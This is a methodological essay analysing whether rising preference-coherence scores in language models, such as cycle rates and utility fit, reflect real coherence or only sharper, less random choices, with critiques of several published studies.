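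Fiebig and colleagues, in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), allowed people to differ both in their tastes and in how randomly they chose, and compared several such models on ten data sets. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), called attempts to separate the two "misguided". They argued that the data identify only the product of scale and taste, so a better fit shows only that the new model describes that product more flexibly. Hess and Train, in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (2017), extended the criticism to further models.

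Hess and Rose exempted studies that tie the scale to something measurable about the person or the situation, including Swait and Louviere's. For language models, temperature is an unusually good quantity to use because researchers can set it themselves. Post-training has no comparable setting, and it can change both the values and the noise.

### The argument for a confound

The case against reading higher scores as greater coherence has three steps.

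1. Post-training usually makes a model's choices sharper, although most of the direct evidence concerns judgments and arbitrary picks.
2. If the order of preference stays the same, sharper choices improve the usual scores.
3. A better score after post-training therefore does not, by itself, show that the model's preferences have become more coherent.

The two ordered choosers illustrate the second step. If researchers record one answer for each of the three pairs, the unsharp chooser's answers form a cycle 24% of the time and the sharp chooser's 1% of the time. A utility model also fits the sharp chooser's answers better, because they are easier to predict. The second step does not apply to cycles in the true majority choices, because sharpening cannot create or remove them.

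Post-training could still improve coherence, and a very low cycle rate in a sharp model is good evidence that its majority choices are mostly consistent, since sharpening a cyclic chooser from 0.6 to 0.99 would raise its cycle rate from 28% to 97%. Comparing the sharp model with its base model is harder, because at 0.6 an ordered chooser produces cycles 24% of the time, a cyclic one 28%, and a coin 25%. A base model that scores in that range may already have had a consistent order.

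A serious objection to separating sharpness from coherence is that reliably acting on a preference order is part of having one. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, a model that picks its supposed favorite 60% of the time has a weak preference, and anyone who delegated decisions to it would get the option it supposedly likes less 40% of the time. On this view, a model that moves from 60% to 99% has become more coherent. The swap index is consistent with this view, since only a perfectly predictable chooser can get the best score.

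One reply draws on a distinction Helzner borrows from the philosopher Isaac Levi, between an agent's commitment to a standard and its performance. People who accept the laws of arithmetic still make mistakes, and making fewer does not change the laws they accept. Similarly, a model's majority choices can form an order that its individual answers follow more or less reliably. A chooser with sharp but cyclic preferences is very reliable and has no order to follow, so reliability alone is not coherence. Anyone who still counts reliability toward coherence must accept that lowering the temperature makes an ordered model more coherent.

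Sharp answers to one prompt may also not be reliable in the objection's sense. In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, lydianottingham quotes Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes in wording and context, and weak ones, which show up on average but flip under different conditions. A model could pick A 99% of the time under one wording and B 99% of the time under another. Its choices would be sharp under both wordings, but a person could not rely on it to pick either option consistently.

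The objection still partly holds when probabilities are near one half. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it is hardly reasonable to treat a probability of 0.51 as a clear choice, and at exactly 0.5 there is no majority choice. If all of a base model's probabilities are that close to even, the model barely has a preference order for post-training to preserve, and it becomes hard to tell whether post-training sharpened an existing preference or created a new one.

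## Why more predictable choices produce fewer preference cycles

A model with a perfectly consistent order of preference can still produce a preference cycle, because one stray answer among three comparisons may be enough. Cycles become rarer as the model follows its order more reliably, so the cycle rate partly measures how predictable the model's choices are.

### How often noise alone makes a cycle

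Suppose a model's majority choices rank A over B over C. A researcher asks about each pair once, in separate prompts, and each answer independently follows the ranking with probability q. The three answers can come out in eight ways, and two of them are cycles:

- The model follows the ranking on the first two pairs, picking A over B and B over C, but then picks C over A. This has probability q²(1 − q).
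- The model goes against the ranking on the first two pairs, picking B over A and C over B, but then picks A over C. This has probability q(1 − q)².

Adding the two gives the chance of a cycle:

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)[q + (1 − q)] = q(1 − q)

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, get the same result for a sports tournament in which the better player wins each match with the same probability p. They find that cycles in each of the two directions have density ½p(1 − p).

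If the majority choices themselves form a cycle, the sum is different. The answers then form a cycle when the model follows all three majority choices or goes against all three, which has probability

q³ + (1 − q)³ = 1 − 3q(1 − q)

| Probability of each majority choice (q) | Cycle rate if the majority choices form an order | Cycle rate if they form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
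| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

As q rises from just above 0.5 to 0.99, the cycle rate of an ordered model falls by a factor of about 25, even though its order never changes. Over the same range, the cycle rate of a cyclic model nearly quadruples.

The derivation assumes that the answers are independent. Asking each question in a separate prompt ensures this, but asking them all in a single conversation might not. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) describes a method that draws a ranking at random and answers every question according to it. Across many runs, each option wins half of its comparisons with any other, yet no run contains a cycle.

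The derivation also assumes that the model picks the higher-ranked option with the same probability in every pair. Otherwise, a model with a consistent ranking can produce more cycles than coin flips would. The person in the earlier example, who picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.9 but A over C with probability only 0.6, has a cycle rate of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.33. If a model had these choice probabilities at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would bring its cycle rate below 2%.

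### Cycles that sharpening cannot remove

A long list of options may contain both kinds of triple. Let c be the share of triples whose majority choices form a cycle, and let s be the model's sharpness, 2q − 1, again the same for every pair. Since q(1 − q) equals (1 − s²)/4, averaging over the two kinds of triple gives

expected cycle rate = (1 − s²) × ¼ + s² × c

So the expected cycle rate is a weighted average of one quarter, the rate for coin flips, and c, the quantity the researcher wants to know. The weight on c is the square of the sharpness. At q = 0.6 the sharpness is 0.2, so the weight on c is only 4%. A model in which a tenth of the triples are truly cyclic would have an expected cycle rate of 24.4%, compared with 24% for a model with none. At q = 0.99 the same two models would have rates of 10.6% and 1%.

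The formula also shows that sharpening leaves the cycle rate unchanged when c is exactly one quarter. Suppose a chooser tosses a coin once for each pair and always follows the result. This chooser is perfectly predictable, but two of the eight possible results for a triple are cycles, so on average a quarter of the triples are cyclic. A second chooser who tosses the coin again for every choice is completely random, and has the same expected cycle rate of 25%.

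The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out the statistics of such coin-flip choices in 1940, when they proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting cycles. They also found the maximum number of cycles possible for a given number of options. With five options, at most half of the triples can be cyclic, but with the 500 options in Mazeika and colleagues' list, the maximum is 25.15%, barely above the coin-flip rate.

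Uniform sharpening makes each cyclic triple more likely to produce a cycle, but across a long list of options it can hardly ever raise the overall cycle rate, because the limit, c, can hardly exceed one quarter. In practice the rate will almost always fall. A rate below 1%, such as Mazeika and colleagues reported for large models, is still informative because it leaves little room for either noise or cyclic majority choices. A fall from 24% to 10% is much less informative, because sharpening alone could produce it in a model where a tenth of the triples were cyclic all along.

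Asking the questions again helps separate the two kinds of cycle, because the chooser with the written list repeats the same cycles while the one who keeps tossing coins produces new ones. Pokharel and colleagues measured both cycles within a run and agreement between runs when models ranked homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model always had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model had the most stable rankings between runs. If a study reports only one of these measures, which model comes out best could therefore depend on the measure it reports.

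Repeating questions also gives a rough benchmark for the cycle rate. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, estimates people's error rates by asking the same question twice. Someone with a fixed preference who errs with probability e will give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). With q = 1 − e, that is twice the chance of an accidental cycle. If a model gives different answers to 18% of repeated questions, noise should produce cycles in about 9% of its triples. A much higher cycle rate would suggest real cycles, though noise that differs greatly between pairs can also raise it, as in the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

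Some of the inconsistency in language models is more than simple noise. Chawla and colleagues compared the choices of seven open-weight models with what independent noise around a single scale of value could produce. The models' choices differed significantly from that pattern, even with the prompt wording and option order held fixed. These deviations weren't necessarily all cycles in the majority choices, because the test also counts cases like the 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 example, where the majority choices form an order.

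### From Tversky's students to Llama

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's preference cycles are real. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed gambles to produce them. His main set had five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so the same people would choose the better odds and complete a cycle.

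Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose this way. Each of them chose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. But Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985 with a corrected test and found only one significant violation, according to *Transitivity of Preferences* by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober.

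Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, only two significantly violated their model of transitive choice, and both came from the same person. Those two contained 29 and 46 cycles out of 200 triples. The other 52 contained from 0 to 55, and choosing by coin toss would produce 50 on average. The number of cycles was therefore a poor guide to whether a person's preferences were really inconsistent.

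Song and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on language models. They tested five base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the chat or instruct version of each. They used three sets of gambles from Tversky and two from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (2014). Each set has five gambles, which make ten pairs, or 20 questions when each pair appears in both orders. The researchers wrote every question in six formats, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. With ten random seeds for each version of a question, the ten models made 60,000 choices.

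For each of the 300 combinations of language model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders, for 20 answers per pair, and tested two models of transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the majority choices to form a ranking. The mixture model requires every answer to follow some consistent ranking, but the ranking may change from one answer to the next.

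They used a Bayes factor to compare each of these models with an unconstrained one that allows any choice probabilities. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed answers are under the constrained model than under the unconstrained one. A factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 counted as a violation, and anything in between was inconclusive.

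Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Ten were violations of the mixture model and one was a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, so the wording probably played a part. Song and colleagues do not report how many results were inconclusive, so it is unclear how many of the other 589 factors support transitivity.

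Two details in the paper suggest some caution about the data. The published list of ten random seeds contains one number twice, so one answer in ten may duplicate another. One of the gamble sets, as Song and colleagues list it, also differs from Tversky's original. It includes one gamble with a 10/24 chance of 4.75 and another with the same chance of 4.24, which makes the choice between them trivial.

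### Did post-training create the violations?

At face value, the results suggest that post-training made the models less coherent, since the base models faced the same gambles and never violated either model of transitivity. Song and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may have made the models' answers more variable. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that post-training usually makes choices more predictable, and the paper reports no measure of choice entropy that could show whether these models were an exception.

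The violations are also weaker evidence of cycles than they appear, because a chooser whose majority choices form an order can still violate the mixture model. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor choosing where to meet a student. He picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form an order. But if every choice followed some consistent ranking, he would have to pick the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. Any ranking that puts the coffee shop above the alumni center must also put the library above the alumni center or the coffee shop above the library, and he makes each of those choices only 10% of the time. Ten of the 11 violations in the Llama study could be of this kind, and only one is substantial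 evidence that a model's majority choices formed a cycle.

Passing the mixture test may also be only weak evidence that the base models' preferences are coherent. A mixture of orders rules out a cycle only when the cycle's three choice probabilities average more than two thirds, so a model whose choice probabilities all lie between one third and two thirds automatically satisfies the mixture model. A model that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6, would therefore pass the test no matter how many answers the researchers collected. If post-training raised those probabilities to 0.99, the model would fail, even though its majority choices would form the same cycle as before.

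This model violates weak stochastic transitivity, but 20 answers per pair are too few to show it. A test's statistical power, the probability that it will detect a real violation, depends on sharpness. A simple test might count a cycle only if the model makes each of the three choices at least 15 times out of 20. For any one of those choices, a fair coin would reach that threshold about 2% of the time.

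- If each majority choice has probability 0.6, the model reaches 15 out of 20 on a given pair 12.6% of the time, and on all three pairs only 0.2% of the time.
- If each has probability 0.9, it reaches 15 on a given pair 98.9% of the time, and on all three 97% of the time.

The test would almost never catch the unsharp model and almost always catch the sharp one, although their majority choices form the same cycle. For each pair to have a 90% chance of showing a clear majority at a probability of 0.6, researchers would need about 210 answers per pair instead of 20. (Song and colleagues' Bayes factors work differently from this simple test, but they draw on the same 20 answers.)

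Regenwetter and colleagues estimated the power of their test of the mixture model by simulating 1,000 choosers who violated the model, also with 20 answers per pair. The test detected 76.6% of them. This figure doesn't cover anyone whose choice probabilities all lie between one third and two thirds, because such choosers satisfy the model.

Position bias can also make a base model look transitive. Suppose a model always answers "Gamble 1". Adding up the answers from both orders gives every gamble exactly 10 wins out of 20 against every other, so every pair ties. The three base models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* came close to this.

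The Bayes factors for such a model can be worked out from a footnote in Song and colleagues' paper, which gives the share of all possible choice probabilities that satisfy each model of transitivity. For five gambles, the shares are 12% for weak stochastic transitivity and 5% for the mixture model. If every combination of choice probabilities is equally likely before the experiment, the Bayes factor is the probability of transitivity after seeing the answers divided by its probability before.

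Exact ties don't show which gamble in any pair is the majority choice, so the probability of weak stochastic transitivity stays at 12%, and its Bayes factor is 1, which is inconclusive. But the ties do suggest that all the choice probabilities are near one half, where the mixture model holds automatically. The mixture model's probability rises from 5% to about 94%, which gives a Bayes factor of about 19 out of a possible 20. A language model that never compares the gambles would therefore produce nearly the strongest possible evidence that its preferences are transitive.

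That is close to the pattern Song and colleagues found, since the mixture model was consistently the best description of the base models. This doesn't prove that those models had no preferences, because many consistent choosers would also satisfy the mixture model. But it does make the comparison between base and post-trained models weak evidence. Sharpening may have exposed cycles that the base models already had. Seven violations were also concentrated in one small model, which suggests that its particular training may matter more than post-training in general.

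Because the Llama models are open, researchers could compare each base model's majority choices with those of its post-trained version, reading the choice probabilities directly from the tokens to avoid sampling noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) later used token probabilities to study moral choices, but did not compare base models with assistants. DeepSeek's majority choices formed an order in 9 of 12 sets of questions, but it did not follow an order at least 90% of the time on every pair in any set. GPT-5.2's majority choices formed an order in 10 sets, and it met that 90% threshold in 6.

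## Why predictable choices make a utility function fit better

Utility fit has much the same weakness as the cycle rate. If a language model's choices are very random, even the correct utilities will predict them badly. A rise in utility fit can therefore mean that the model's preferences have become more orderly, or only that its answers have become easier to predict.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given the randomness in the choices. If a model ranks its options in a perfect order but picks the higher-ranked option of any pair only 60% of the time, the ceiling for predicting single answers is 60%.

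Researchers can raise the ceiling by asking each question several times and predicting the majority label, the option chosen most often. If this model answers ten times, the higher-ranked option wins outright 63% of the time and ties 20% of the time. Splitting ties evenly gives a ceiling of 73%. With 20 answers, the ceiling is 81%.

| Probability of picking the higher-ranked option | Ceiling for single answers | Ceiling for majority of 10 | Ceiling for majority of 20 |
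|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Every row has the same perfectly coherent order of preference. Majority labels remove nearly all the noise once the probability reaches about 0.8, but they leave much of it when a model's choices are close to even.

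Fitted utilities are rarely perfect, of course. Let a be the share of pairs in which the fitted utilities pick the model's true majority choice, and let Q be the chance that the recorded label matches that choice, which is the ceiling in the table. If Q is the same for every pair, a prediction counts as correct when both match or when both miss, so

accuracy = aQ + (1 − a)(1 − Q) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(Q − ½)

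Accuracy above chance is the product of how well a single ranking describes the model's preferences and how reliably the labels record them. For example, suppose the fitted utilities correctly predict 92% of a model's true majority choices. If the model picks the option it prefers 60% of the time, these utilities score 58% when the labels are single answers and 76% when each label is the majority of 20 answers. If the model picks it 99% of the time, the same utilities score 91% and 92%.

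Researchers can estimate the ceiling by collecting two separate batches of answers to the same questions. If the majority labels from the two batches agree on a share r of the pairs, then

Q = ½ + ½√(2r − 1)

again assuming that the model is equally sharp on every pair. Two batches that agree on 61% of pairs imply a ceiling of about 73%. A utility model that scores 70% against such labels is doing nearly as well as anything could. If the two batches always agreed, the same 70% would mean that the utilities were wrong about three in ten of the model's firm choices.

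### When the best-fitting utilities are infinite

Very sharp choices cause a different problem. They are easy to predict, but they no longer determine how far apart the utilities should be.

Suppose a model picks A over B in all 20 answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the value of A exceeds the value of B by Δ, the probability of getting those 20 answers is

[1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))]²⁰

This is 0.87 for a gap of 5 and 0.999 for a gap of 10, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. A larger gap always fits slightly better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Statisticians call this "separation" when it happens in logistic regression.

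The same thing can happen with a long list of options. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025), which studies when such fits exist, credits the mathematician Lester Ford with the condition for the Bradley-Terry model. Ford's 1957 condition requires that, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other at least once. A model that always follows one ranking fails the condition because its top option never loses. A single stray answer can be enough to make a gap finite. If B wins one of the 20 answers, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.9.

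Software still returns finite numbers for perfectly consistent choices, because something keeps the fitted gap from growing without limit. One common method is to penalize large values. If we subtract λΔ²/2 from the logarithm of the probability above, the 20 identical answers give a gap of 2.1 when λ is 1, which implies that the model would pick A 89% of the time. When λ is 0.01, the gap is 5.8, which implies 99.7%. Another method is to stop the fit after a fixed number of steps. With simple gradient ascent on the log-probability, each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap. In both cases, the reported gap depends largely on the penalty or number of steps the researcher chose.

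If each option in Thurstone's model has its own variance, the model can fit perfectly consistent choices either by pushing the means apart or by leaving the means where they are and shrinking the variances to zero. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every variance at one, so the model can fit more consistent choices only by widening the gaps between the means, and the paper's μ-decisiveness score depends on those gaps.

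The higher-ranked option still gets the higher utility, so predictions of which option the model will choose remain sound. Claims about how much more a model values one thing than another are less reliable, because they depend on the size of the difference between their utilities.

### Coherence and scale in 23 chat models

The main evidence that utility fit improves as language models grow comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models on their list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models they list are all chat models, so the experiment compares small chat models with large ones and does not directly measure how post-training changed any of them.

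The researchers asked about each chosen pair ten times in each order at temperature 1, which gave 20 answers per pair. They chose the pairs adaptively. They first paired every outcome with two others at random and fitted initial utilities. They then added batches of up to 500 pairs, favoring pairs whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons and had similar fitted utilities, and refitted after each batch. This produced 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs. They fitted a Thurstone model to these pairs, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. They tested the fit on other pairs, picked at random, by converting both the fitted and observed probabilities to hard labels and counting how often the labels agreed.

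The study compares three scores with each model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to measure scale. Average confidence is the share of a pair's answers that went to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. The researchers also fitted utilities to a simulated model that answers every question by coin flip.

| Score | Correlation with exam result | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
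| Average confidence | 0.87 | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Cycle rate | −0.79 (using its logarithm) | 33% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | 0.76 | 50.3% | 92.0% |

Coin flips score above 50% on confidence because 20 flips seldom split evenly. The expected figure is 58.8%, almost exactly what the simulation gave.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that larger models' preferences are more complete. But they caution that confidence alone doesn't show whether those preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". The cycle rate and the accuracy of the fitted utilities are supposed to settle that.

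It is not clear how the study counts cycles. Mazeika and colleagues say they sampled triples of outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle, but the appendix they cite for the method is about something else in both the first version and the NeurIPS version. The 33% rate they report for coin flips doesn't settle the question either, because four possible rules all give other rates. With one answer per pair, coin flips form cycles in 25% of triples. With majorities of 20 answers, the rate is 14% if a tied pair can never be part of a cycle, 25% if researchers break ties at random, and 40% if a tie can count in either direction.

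Counting cycles in single answers lets more noise into the score than counting them in majorities. If a model with a perfectly consistent order picks the option it ranks higher 90% of the time, single answers form cycles in 9% of triples, and majorities of 20 answers almost never do. At 60%, the figures are 24% and 15%. Even a count based on majorities would therefore find many cycles in a small model that had a consistent order but often chose against it.

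### How much of the trend sharpness could explain

Average confidence is simply a measure of sharpness, so its rise with scale is the possible confound itself and can't count as independent evidence of coherence. (It does include one complication. A model that always answers "A" gets a confidence of 50% once the two orders are combined, which Mazeika and colleagues take to be its way of expressing indifference.)

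GPT-4o's low cycle rate shows that it has something close to an order over these outcomes. If its preferences were firm but randomly arranged, a quarter of triples would form cycles, but only 2.5% do. Its 92% accuracy also rules out random arrangement, because no single scale of value could predict such preferences on new pairs. The cycle rate is weaker support for the study's bigger claim, that this order emerges with scale. That claim requires evidence that smaller models lack an order, and their higher cycle rates could come from noise around an order they already have.

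Accuracy is harder to judge because the study took several precautions that reduce the effect of noise. Using the majority of 20 answers as the label keeps the accuracy ceiling high unless choice probabilities are close to one half. The fit should also tolerate noise well. Each outcome appears in about 36 training pairs on average, or over 700 answers, so researchers could probably recover a model's order of preference reasonably well even if it picks its favorites only 60% of the time. Most of the loss would come from unreliable test labels. By the formula above, if a small model picks its favorites 60% of the time, utilities that match 92% of its true majority choices would score 76% against the test labels. The study's accuracy plot runs from 65% to 100%, so that 16-point difference would cover nearly half its range.

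Even GPT-4o's ceiling is uncertain. Its average confidence of 90.3% could come from about 90% confidence on every pair, which would put the ceiling near 100%. It could also come from full confidence on 81% of pairs and always answering "A" on the other 19%. Answers on those other pairs would split ten to ten between the two options, and the ceiling would be about 90% if the labels of tied pairs are arbitrary. The second explanation may be closer to the truth, since Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o often favors the letter "A" when its confidence is low. The actual accuracy of 92% comes from randomly chosen pairs, which are probably easier than the close pairs used to fit the utilities. The 8% of misses could be mostly ties or real departures from the order.

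The published correlations with the exam result are 0.87 for confidence and 0.76 for accuracy. If confidence and accuracy correlate with each other at about 0.87 across the models, accuracy has no remaining linear relationship with the exam result once confidence is held fixed. The study doesn't report that third correlation, but it could be calculated directly from the study's data. Holding confidence fixed might also be too strict, because having a clear order of preference may itself make a model more confident.

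In a later study, Wang and colleagues report the same two trends on a set of Quora questions. Across their 20 models, the cycle rate fell with capability (a correlation of −0.67) and the average distance of choice probabilities from one half rose (0.51). They conclude that more capable models have more transitive preferences, but the second trend could have caused part of the first. Some weak models with a strong position bias also contributed to the correlation between capability and cycles. Without them, it was −0.60 on the Quora questions and only −0.25 on a set of professional tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant.

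Newer models score so well that utility fit hardly distinguishes between them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the 28 fitted scales for seven recent models predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Averages by topic ranged from 98.6% for choices about saving the lives of people of various religions to 92.1% for choices about government policies. The models' policy preferences may be less orderly or just less firm, and the accuracies are consistent with either explanation without a noise ceiling for each topic.

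*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1, with 144 classroom scenarios and ten answers to each of the 10,296 possible pairs. Only 0.22% of the sampled triples were cycles, yet the fitted utilities matched only 92.79% of the choices. If the 7% of misses were scattered at random over the pairs, they would form cycles in almost 7% of triples, about thirty times the observed rate. The misses must therefore mostly involve scenarios that the model ranks close together. Ties could also account for them. If GPT-5.1 always answered "A" on one pair in seven, the five answers in each order would cancel out, and the utilities would mismatch the arbitrary label on about half of those pairs. That would explain the 7% of misses with almost no incoherence.

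The choice of scenarios also helped the utility function fit. For every teaching principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it, so two thirds of all pairs combine scenarios of different types. A model that only preferred good teaching to bad would choose easily and predictably in many of those pairs.

High accuracy on majority labels can also hide inconsistencies that are not cycles. The deviations from simple noise that Chawla and colleagues found violate strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than having no cycles. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B and B over C more often than not must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The condition holds in any random utility model whose options all have the same noise distribution. The Thurstone model in *Utility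 Engineering* lets the variance differ between options, so it can violate the condition. For example, if A, B and C have means of 3.3, 0.3 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0 and 3, the model picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 54% of the time, and A over C only 78% of the time. The majority choices still form an order. So one scale of value can predict most of a model's majority choices even if it describes the choice probabilities badly.

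### Findings that sharpness alone would not produce

Several of the study's other results are harder to attribute to sharpness, because they connect a model's utilities to something other than the choices used to fit them.

A chooser has the expected utility property if it values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. For example, a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles and to plain outcomes, then measured how far the gambles' utilities were, on average, from this weighted average. Models with better exam results had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was −0.68 when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own, as when the gamble was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and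 the outcomes were wins by individual candidates.

A chooser with firm but arbitrarily ordered preferences would have no reason to put gambles near these averages. Sharpness could still contribute, since less noisy answers give more accurate utilities and therefore smaller errors. A model can also do fairly well just by ranking a 50–50 gamble anywhere between its two outcomes, because the error then can't be more than half the gap between them. Some of the improvement may come from larger models learning to do this, which is a real gain in coherence but falls short of calculating an average. In a very sharp model, the fitting procedure also partly sets the gaps that the test depends on.

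The most useful comparison comes from a test of whether models value some states as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out, with stated probabilities. They checked whether the utilities of the starting states matched the value of the end states they were likely to lead to. The mismatch shrank with scale (correlation −0.56). When they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the mismatch stayed high (correlation 0.13).

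Larger models are presumably about equally sharp in both conditions, so if sharpness alone reduced the mismatch, it should have done so in both. The result is less clear evidence that the models reason about means and ends, because a model that favors hard work and promotions but ignores the stated probabilities might produce the same pattern.

The researchers also recorded a model's internal activations as it read a single outcome, and trained linear probes (weighted sums of those activations) to predict the outcome's fitted mean and variance. They then used these predictions to forecast the model's choices. The forecasts were little better than chance for small models and nearly as accurate as the ordinary fitted utilities for Llama 3.3 70B.

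The probe takes one outcome at a time, so it could not predict preferences well if they arose separately for each pair. But the comparison between small and large models is again hard to interpret, because noisy choices give the probe noisier targets and limit how accurate it can be. Larger models also provide more activations for the probe to use. And a successful probe might be detecting something that only correlates with the model's choices, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds.

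Agreement across versions of the questions is good evidence that a model's preference order is stable. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. They also varied the punctuation, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and in another test put the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The mean utilities from the different versions were highly correlated in each case. A model that made firm choices but ranked the options in a new arbitrary order for each version would have produced correlations near zero. Both models tested come from the same company and presumably make quite predictable choices, so the results support the claim that these two models have a stable preference order, but not that preferences become more ordered with scale.

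Larger models also have more similar utilities. The similarity rose with the models' exam results, and noise is unlikely to explain much of this, given how many answers went into each utility. Two models that choose predictably but rank outcomes in unrelated orders would not have similar utilities. Shared training data could explain the similarity, as the researchers suggest. Similar post-training could also explain it, since every model they compared is an assistant.

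The evidence from free-form tasks is more mixed. The researchers asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, then checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was more than 60% of the time. Sharpness could raise this score directly, because a model that usually gives its likeliest answer will name its favorite more often. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether preferences affect effort. Models were promised that an outcome they ranked either high or low would receive funding if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When models were told to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could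 do better when asked. The fitted utilities therefore don't seem to act as incentives in these tasks.

### Why stable utilities across temperatures do not answer the objection

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and found that the means barely changed, with correlations above 0.99. Changing the number of answers per question affected GPT-4o's utilities more than changing the temperature did. However, varying the temperature in this way may not directly test whether sharpness matters.

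We would expect high correlations even if sharpness were driving the scores. Changing the temperature cannot change the majority choice in a single-letter answer, so the order of the options must stay the same, apart from sampling error. The fitted gaps may all grow or shrink, but multiplying all the values by the same positive number does not change a correlation.

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model gives three options the values 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature doubles them to 4, 2 and 0.

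| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the three options | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Ceiling for single answers | 78% | 91% |
| Cycle rate for single answers | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Changing the temperature cut the cycle rate by more than three quarters and raised the ceiling by 13 points. These effects don't show up in the correlation between the two sets of values, which is exactly 1.

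The Thurstone fit has free variances, so a lower temperature can show up as smaller variances while the means stay the same. This makes the means even less informative about sharpness, and the check covered only the means. Testing whether temperature affects the evidence for coherence would require the cycle rate, confidence and accuracy at each temperature, which the paper doesn't report.

The two models were also a poor choice for detecting the effect. If GPT-4o picks an option with probability 0.99, doubling the temperature lowers this only to 0.91, and a majority of 20 answers still identifies its favorite almost every time. The objection is about comparing such models with smaller, less decisive ones, so a better test would raise GPT-4o's temperature until its average confidence matched a small model's, and then compare their cycle rates and accuracies. If GPT-4o still did much better,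 its preferences would be more orderly than the small model's for some reason other than sharpness.

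## Decisiveness reported as preference coherence in fine-tuned models

In several studies from 2026, researchers fine-tuned a finished assistant for a narrow purpose and found that its preferences became less decisive, which looks like sharpening in reverse. They often report this as a loss of coherence, but the score they use, μ-decisiveness, depends as much on how sharp a model's choices are as on whether those choices form an order.

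### How the score behaves

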